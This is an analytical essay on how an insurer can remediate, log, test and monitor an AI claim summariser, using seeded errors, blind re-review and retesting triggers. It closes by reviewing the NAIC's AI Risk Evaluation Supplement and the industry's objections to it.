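Suppose a change to the prompt on 1 March made the summariser leave out how pipes had failed, and an appeal revealed the fault at the end of May. The insurer could proceed as follows.

1. Stop using the faulty prompt and suspend routine deletion of records.
2. Run the old and new prompts on known files to confirm when the fault began.
3. List every file that the faulty prompt touched.
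4. Reopen the decisions that the fault could have changed, using the original documents.
5. Pay what is owed and send each person a corrected letter.
6. Correct any copies of the error in other records, such as fraud referrals.

At 10,000 summaries a month, the list would contain 30,000 files. Suppose 1,200 of them concern escaped water, and adjusters refused 150 of these as gradual leakage. At 124 minutes each, reading those 150 files in full would take 310 hours. Experts could read a sample of the other 1,050 water claims, and of other kinds of claim, in case the prompt also led the summaries to omit the causes of fires or falls.

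The insurer should select files to review by the prompt that produced the summary, because a search for the word "leakage" would miss summaries whose only fault was omitting "suddenly". If the cause was a model version or an outdated policy document, the review has to cover every tool that used it. For a chatbot, the insurer has to go through past conversations to find people who never filed a claim because the chatbot gave them a wrong answer.

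Waiting for complaints would leave most of the errors in place. If policyholders disputed 11.5% of the 150 refusals, the insurer would hear about only 17. Other policyholders may have missed the deadline to appeal. Medicare Advantage members have 65 days from the date on a denial notice to ask the plan to reconsider, according to *Medicare Advantage Rule Limits Reversal of Approved Hospital Stays* (Los Angeles Times). Under a similar limit, anyone refused in early March would be out of time by the end of May. The insurer should therefore reopen these cases itself and allow policyholders to challenge the new decisions.

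Reopening can also hurt people if the insurer uses it to withdraw approvals. Since January 2026, a Medicare Advantage plan that has approved a hospital admission can't reopen the approval because of clinical information it obtained later, though it still can for fraud or an obvious error. An insurer correcting its own fault could adopt a similar rule and leave mistaken payments alone unless there was fraud.

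For the pipe claim, the insurer owes $17,400 and probably interest. In Moffatt's case, the tribunal counted interest from the day Moffatt first asked for the refund. The policyholder may also have borrowed to pay for the repair or lived with a damp kitchen for months. The insurer should ask about such losses before it closes the claim again.

The insurer needs the original records to give reasons, hear appeals and correct past decisions. The Voltaire executive sensibly suggests keeping the information given to the system, the policy documents available to it, the draft, the reviewer's changes and the final letter. The insurer should also keep the model version and the prompt. It should keep the faulty summary with the corrected one, because the supplier may have retired the model by the time a policyholder or regulator asks what went wrong.

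## Monitoring the review and proving that it works

An insurer with the right records can reconstruct how one claim went wrong. The same records, collected across thousands of claims, can help show whether reviewers catch mistakes, but the insurer also needs some measurements that ordinary claims work doesn't produce.

### What to record for each output

The last column of the table gives an invented log for the pipe claim, in which the adjuster approved the faulty summary.

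| Record | Question it answers | Pipe claim |
|---|---|---|
| Model and prompt version | Which other outputs could have the same fault? | Every summary written with that prompt |
| Documents retrieved | Did the model have the evidence? | Yes, including the plumber's note |
| Generated text, before any edits | What did the reviewer see? | "Long-term corrosion and leakage" |
| Reviewer | Was this person qualified, and able to pay the claim? | An adjuster with authority up to $25,000 |
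| Time spent and documents opened | Could the reviewer have checked the text? | Two minutes, without opening the note |
| Changes | Did the reviewer correct the error or only the style? | Reworded the first sentence |
| Reasons | What evidence did the reviewer rely on? | "Agree with summary" |
| Final decision | Did the error affect the policyholder? | Refused, leaving $17,400 unpaid |

This log suggests that the review was a cause as well as the model, because the adjuster had the authority to pay but never opened the note. Without the list of opened documents, the insurer would know only that someone had edited and approved the summary.

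Review time is the easiest of these records to misread. Two minutes is too short to check this claim properly, but 20 minutes might include a phone call, so a long review time doesn't prove that anyone read the file. The insurer also has to update the final decision in the log after an appeal, or an overturned denial will still count as a success.

### Why the override rate alone is ambiguous

The easiest figure to calculate from the logs is the override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers change or reject. It depends on how often the model is wrong (e), how often reviewers catch its errors (c), and how often they change a sound output (s):

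> override rate = e × c + (1 − e) × s

Suppose reviewers check all 10,000 summaries in the invented monthly caseload and never change a correct one. If 5% of the summaries contain errors and reviewers catch 70% of those, they should correct 350 summaries, or 3.5%. If the logs show only 40 corrections (0.4%), two simple explanations fit equally well. The reviewers may still catch 70% of errors, in which case the error rate is about 0.6% and they miss around 17 faulty summaries. Or the error rate may still be 5%, in which case they catch only 8% of the faulty summaries and miss 460.

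Needless edits make the override rate even harder to interpret. Reviewers who caught no errors but reworded one sound summary in 250 would also produce a rate of about 0.4%. Even the expected 3.5% doesn't prove that the review works, because reviewers could reach it with 150 real corrections and 200 changes to sound summaries, while catching only 30% of the errors.

The expected override rate also depends on which outputs people review. In the routing example, the automatic checks sent experts 1,350 summaries, of which 400 were faulty. If the experts catch 70% of the faulty summaries, they should correct about 21% of all the summaries they review. An override rate of 3.5% would imply that they caught only about 12% of the faulty ones.

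### Planting errors to measure the catch rate

A seeded error is one that the insurer places in a reviewer's queue and removes before any decision is made. Because the insurer knows where the seeded errors are, it can directly measure the share that reviewers catch.

1. Take a closed claim with a summary that experts have checked against the whole file.
2. Make one material change to a copy, such as deleting "suddenly".
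3. Send the copy through the normal queue to someone who hasn't worked on the claim.
4. When the reviewer finishes, remove the copy and show them the error.
5. Count the error as caught only if the reviewer corrected it.

The last step matters because a reviewer can edit a draft without correcting the mistake, as some of the physicians answering patient messages did. The insurer should also include some unaltered summaries that experts have found to be sound, to measure how often reviewers make them worse.

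If reviewers catch 35 of 50 seeded errors, the observed catch rate is 70%, with a 95% Wilson interval from 56% to 81%, which excludes a catch rate of 8%. If the insurer had set a rule beforehand that the lower end must be above 50%, 35 catches would pass and 30 would fail, because the interval for 30 starts at 46%.

The seeds also have to resemble the model's real errors. Suppose 40 of the 50 seeds were wrong amounts, of which reviewers caught 32, and the other ten were omissions, of which they caught three. The total is still 35, or 70%, but if half of the real errors are omissions, reviewers would catch only about 55% of real errors. If three-quarters are omissions, roughly the share among major errors in the medical notes, they would catch about 43%. Ten omissions are also too few to measure the catch rate well, since the confidence interval for three out of ten runs from 11% to 60%. An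 insurer that worries most about missing words should plant many more omissions.

Airport security has long used the same method, called threat image projection. Software adds a fictional weapon or explosive to the X-ray image of a real bag, then tells the screener whether they found it. In 2005, Franziska Hofer and Adrian Schwaninger examined whether the results could be used to assess individual screeners. They recommended pooling enough results for statistical analysis and using a large, representative library of images. They also warned that some images are harder than others, a problem that claims departments would share.

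Seeding errors may improve review as well as measure it. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues used simulated baggage searches to show that people miss more targets when targets are rare, and in 2007 they tested a remedy. Short bursts of practice with many targets and full feedback helped people keep finding rare targets afterwards. The practice made people more willing to report a target but didn't help them see better, so it could also increase false alarms. An insurer that planted errors in a third of the summaries during a test week might measure a better catch rate than its reviewers achieve in an ordinary month, when errors are rarer.

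### Having a second expert review the same output

Seeded errors are artificial, so the insurer also needs to look for real ones. In blind re-review, a second expert takes a random sample of already reviewed outputs and checks the model's original text against the file. The second expert doesn't see the first reviewer's changes or conclusion until the end.

An insurer can distinguish between the two explanations for an override rate of 0.4% by using seeding and blind re-review together. The numbers below are the averages it should expect.

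| Explanation | Seeded errors caught, out of 50 | Real errors found by re-review, in 300 summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Few errors, and reviewers catch 70% | 35 | About 2 |
| 5% error rate, and reviewers catch 8% | 4 | 15 |

If re-review found 15 errors in 300 summaries, the confidence interval for the error rate would run from about 3% to 8%, far above 0.6%. Reading 300 files in full, at 124 minutes each, would take 620 hours, so an insurer might check 100 a month and combine the results each quarter.

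The second expert will miss some errors too. A method called capture-recapture, which biologists use to count animals, is meant to correct for this. If the first reviewer finds a errors, the second finds b, and m of those are the same, the estimated total is a × b / m. This assumes that an error found by one reviewer is no more likely to be found by the other. In the earlier example of two readers, each caught 60% of the easy errors and neither caught the omissions. If there are 250 errors of each kind, each reader finds 150 and they have 90 in common, so the estimate is 150 × 150 / 90, or 250, which leaves out every omission. This is a strong reason for the second expert to read the file before the summary.

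### Protecting claimants and staff

A test mustn't delay or damage anyone's claim. Using copies of closed claims reduces that risk, but a copy moving through the normal system could still trigger a letter or a payment. The software should block both, and someone should check each day that the number of seeds removed equals the number added. If a seed is left in a real file, the insurer has created a material error and should treat it as an incident. Closed files still contain medical and financial details, so the insurer should remove names where it can and limit who sees the copies.

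Reviewers should know that the insurer plants errors, but not where. Their targets should allow for the time they spend on files with planted errors, because otherwise the test makes those targets harder to meet. The results can't support a ranking of staff unless each person is tested on many planted errors. If an adjuster catches seven out of ten, the 95% confidence interval for their true catch rate is 40% to 89%, which is wide enough to include both poor and excellent reviewers.

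Comparing results across working conditions is more useful than comparing individual reviewers. If the whole team catches fewer errors late in the afternoon or when the queue is long, warning one adjuster won't help much. An insurer that punishes each miss may also teach reviewers to look for the kinds of error it plants and ignore others. It should use the results to change training and workload, unless there is evidence of something worse, such as reviewers approving files without opening them.

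### When to test again

A catch rate or error rate applies to the system the insurer measured, and that system will change. The table lists five events that should trigger new tests.

| Trigger | What could go wrong in a claim like this one | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier updates the model | Summaries get shorter and lose "suddenly" | Every tool that uses the model |
| Someone changes the prompt | A request for "key findings" leaves out how the pipe failed | The whole tool, on each type of claim |
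| The policy wording changes | The search tool applies the new exclusion to an old loss | Losses from before and after the change |
| A new type of document arrives | A transcript of a plumber's voice message garbles "suddenly" | Files with the new document |
| Errors increase | Reviewers see more summaries that misstate the cause | The affected claims, then the whole tool |

The full test on hundreds of files is too expensive to repeat for every small edit to a prompt. For minor changes, an insurer could run perhaps 50 difficult files with known answers, and save the full test for a new model or a new use. Running the same 50 files each night could also reveal unannounced updates by the supplier. The contract should still require notice of updates, since a small set of files won't expose every change.

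The last trigger needs a numerical threshold. If the insurer re-reviews 100 summaries a month and normally finds about five with errors, it could investigate whenever it finds ten or more. With a stable 5% error rate, the count would reach ten by chance in about 3% of months. If the error rate doubled to 10%, the count would reach ten in the first month about 55% of the time and within two months about 80% of the time.

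A serious fault can stay below such a threshold if it affects only one type of claim. The faulty prompt in the earlier example affected 1,200 water claims out of 30,000 files, so a monthly sample of 100 would contain about four of them. Even if all four had a material error, the number of material errors found would rise only from the usual five to about nine. Testing the new prompt on a few burst-pipe files would have exposed the problem before anyone used it.

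### Monitoring a shared capability

When an insurer uses one model for summaries, extraction, letters and a chatbot, a fault in the model may be hard to detect by monitoring each tool separately. In 2025, Katherine Kellogg and colleagues proposed capability-based monitoring for hospitals. It groups results by what the model has to do, such as summarising, reasoning or translating, because many tools depend on the same capability.

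Some argue that older monitoring methods suit models trained for one task on one population, which may perform worse when the population changes. General language models weren't trained that way, so their weaknesses may instead appear across unrelated tasks.

Suppose that each of the four tools normally drops a decisive qualifier, such as "suddenly", in one of the 100 outputs checked each month. One month, each tool does so in three. For any one tool, three or more would occur by chance about 8% of the time, so its manager might reasonably wait another month. Across all 400 outputs, twelve or more would occur by chance only about once in a thousand months, so the combined results justify checking the model immediately.

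This proposed programme is untested, and it shouldn't replace testing each tool. The letter-writing tool can fail because nobody gave it the adjuster's reason, even if the model writes well. Combining the results also requires every team to label errors the same way, which is probably the hardest part to arrange.

### Who may stop the system

An adjuster who finds a faulty summary should be able to pause that claim without asking anyone. The insurer also needs a named person on duty who can stop the whole tool on credible evidence of a fault, before the cause is known. That person's bonus shouldn't depend on how many claims the tool processes. Someone independent of the team that runs the tool should approve the restart after seeing new test results.

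The insurer can also pause part of a system. If the summariser starts leaving out how pipes failed, adjusters can read the original documents for water claims and keep using the summariser for other claims. If nobody knows which claims are affected, the safest partial measure is probably to stop using the summariser for denials. In the invented caseload, reading the files for all 1,000 denials would take about 2,070 hours, or a month's work for 12 full-time employees.

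The authority to pause an AI tool is of little use if the employees who could handle claims without it no longer work there. Before reducing staff, an insurer should therefore work out how it would handle claims during a pause of several weeks. It should also check that a pause wouldn't delay policyholders' claims.

### What the NAIC expects insurers to show

American regulators have started to ask for evidence of this kind. In December 2023, the NAIC adopted its Model Bulletin, which state insurance departments can issue to the companies they regulate. According to Mondaq's *NAIC Intensifies AI Regulatory Focus* (2026), the bulletin clarifies that existing insurance laws apply to AI and sets expectations for governance, documentation, testing and oversight of outside suppliers. Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance* reports that roughly half the states have adopted it.

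Insurance Journal's *NAIC Releases Highly Anticipated Draft Model Bulletin on Insurers’ AI Use* (2023) quotes the July 2023 draft, under which an insurer's AI programme should define key employees' authority, set escalation procedures, and document monitoring and auditing. An insurer could do all of this on paper even if its adjusters never opened the plumber's note.

The AI Risk Evaluation Supplement helps examiners find out what happens in practice. Twelve states began piloting it in March 2026, according to the minutes of the responsible NAIC committee. Mondaq lists them as California, Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Iowa, Louisiana, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin. Coverager's *7 Takeaways from the Big Data and Artificial Intelligence Working Group* (2026) reports that regulators from these states met nearly every week, with some using the supplement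 in planned examinations and others using it as a separate questionnaire. States could also change the questions, so the pilot will be more useful for finding confusing wording than for comparing insurers.

The table describes the four optional exhibits in version 5.0, which the NAIC released on 31 August 2026 as the *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Evaluation Supplement*.

| Exhibit | What examiners ask about | What it could reveal about a claim summariser |
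|---|---|---|
| A | How many AI systems and models the insurer uses, and where | That the claims department uses one |
| B | The insurer's programme for governing AI | Whether a person is in the loop, how the insurer finds and fixes errors, and whether it cut staff |
| C | Details of high-risk models | The version, validation, monitoring and date of the last test |
| D | The data that models use | Whether it uses images or medical data, for example |

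Exhibit C could easily miss the summariser because the insurer sets the criteria for high risk. Exhibit B's new question about staff cuts is useful because it could show that a company no longer has enough people to review the output or work without the tool. NAIC staff explain in *AI Risk Evaluation Supplement*, a summary of changes, that companies now give a document name and page number in the Exhibit B checklist so that regulators can connect each answer to its source.

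Version 7.0 has more to say about human review. According to The Legal 500's *NAIC Releases Version 7.0 Of Its AI Risk Evaluation Supplement* (2026), it directs regulators to consider three things:

- whether reviewers have real authority to reverse, modify or escalate a decision, and whether documented overrides actually happen
- whether they have the experience and qualifications to evaluate how the tool performs
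- whether the review process supports effective oversight, and whether measures such as override and escalation rates can show that it works

The insurer with 40 corrections a month could document that overrides happen, but its reviewers might still be missing 460 errors, and an examiner who saw only the override rate could not tell. An insurer should therefore answer the last point with its seeded-error and re-review results as well as its override rate, and explain how it chose the seeded errors. Version 7.0 apparently sets no minimum catch rate, so the examiner would still have to judge whether catching 35 out of 50 errors is good enough for denials.

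Other additions cover much of the retesting problem. Examiners can ask whether validation is independent of development and which changes trigger approval, revalidation or closer monitoring. They can also ask how an insurer learns about changes or incidents at an outside supplier. Regulators also pair questions with requests for supporting documents. But they rejected the formal standards of evidence that several commenters proposed, and instead refer examiners to existing NAIC handbooks.

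### Industry objections and the November meeting

Hilton reports in *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks* that trade groups criticised the project heavily before the pilot began. An industry letter in NAIC's collected comments on version 2.0 suggested that a separate NAIC privacy group might be better placed to handle the data questions in Exhibit D. Version 6.0 drew more than 20 comment letters in a 14-day consultation that closed on 30 October 2026. The table summarises the main results, as The Legal 500 describes them.

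| Industry concern | What version 7.0 does |
|---|---|
| Generalised linear models and other fixed formulas already get enough scrutiny | Lets regulators exclude them, but doesn't require it |
| Questions about testing for "proxy relationships" | Removes them |
| Duplicated work | Encourages insurers to ask whether an existing inventory of AI systems will do for Exhibit A |
| Too much information about data | Limits Exhibit D to data used in high-risk models |
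| "Adverse consumer impact" could include lawful actions, such as raising a premium | Keeps the broad definition |
| Questions about general-purpose tools could cover routine office software | Keeps the questions |

The concession on proxies disadvantages claimants. A proxy is a seemingly neutral fact, such as a postcode, that can stand in for something like race. Examiners can still ask about discrimination under general insurance law, but an insurer now has less reason to expect a specific question about discrimination through proxies.

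The regulators seem right to have kept the questions about general-purpose tools, including when one becomes high-risk, because staff can start using a tool for riskier work without anyone buying a new system. The broad definition of harm is more debatable. Version 5.0 counted only outcomes that violated regulatory standards. That definition would have been clearer for insurers but harder to apply to a faulty denial not yet shown to be unlawful.

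The working group planned to present version 7.0 for adoption at the NAIC's autumn meeting. Dechert's *NAIC Fall Meeting* (2026) confirms that the meeting took place in Dallas from 14 to 17 November, but it concerns investment and capital rules. The article in The Legal 500, dated 18 November, still describes the adoption as planned, so the result of any vote remains unconfirmed. Adoption would give examiners an agreed set of optional questions, and each state would still decide when to use them. It wouldn't make the supplement a new insurance law or certify that a system is safe.
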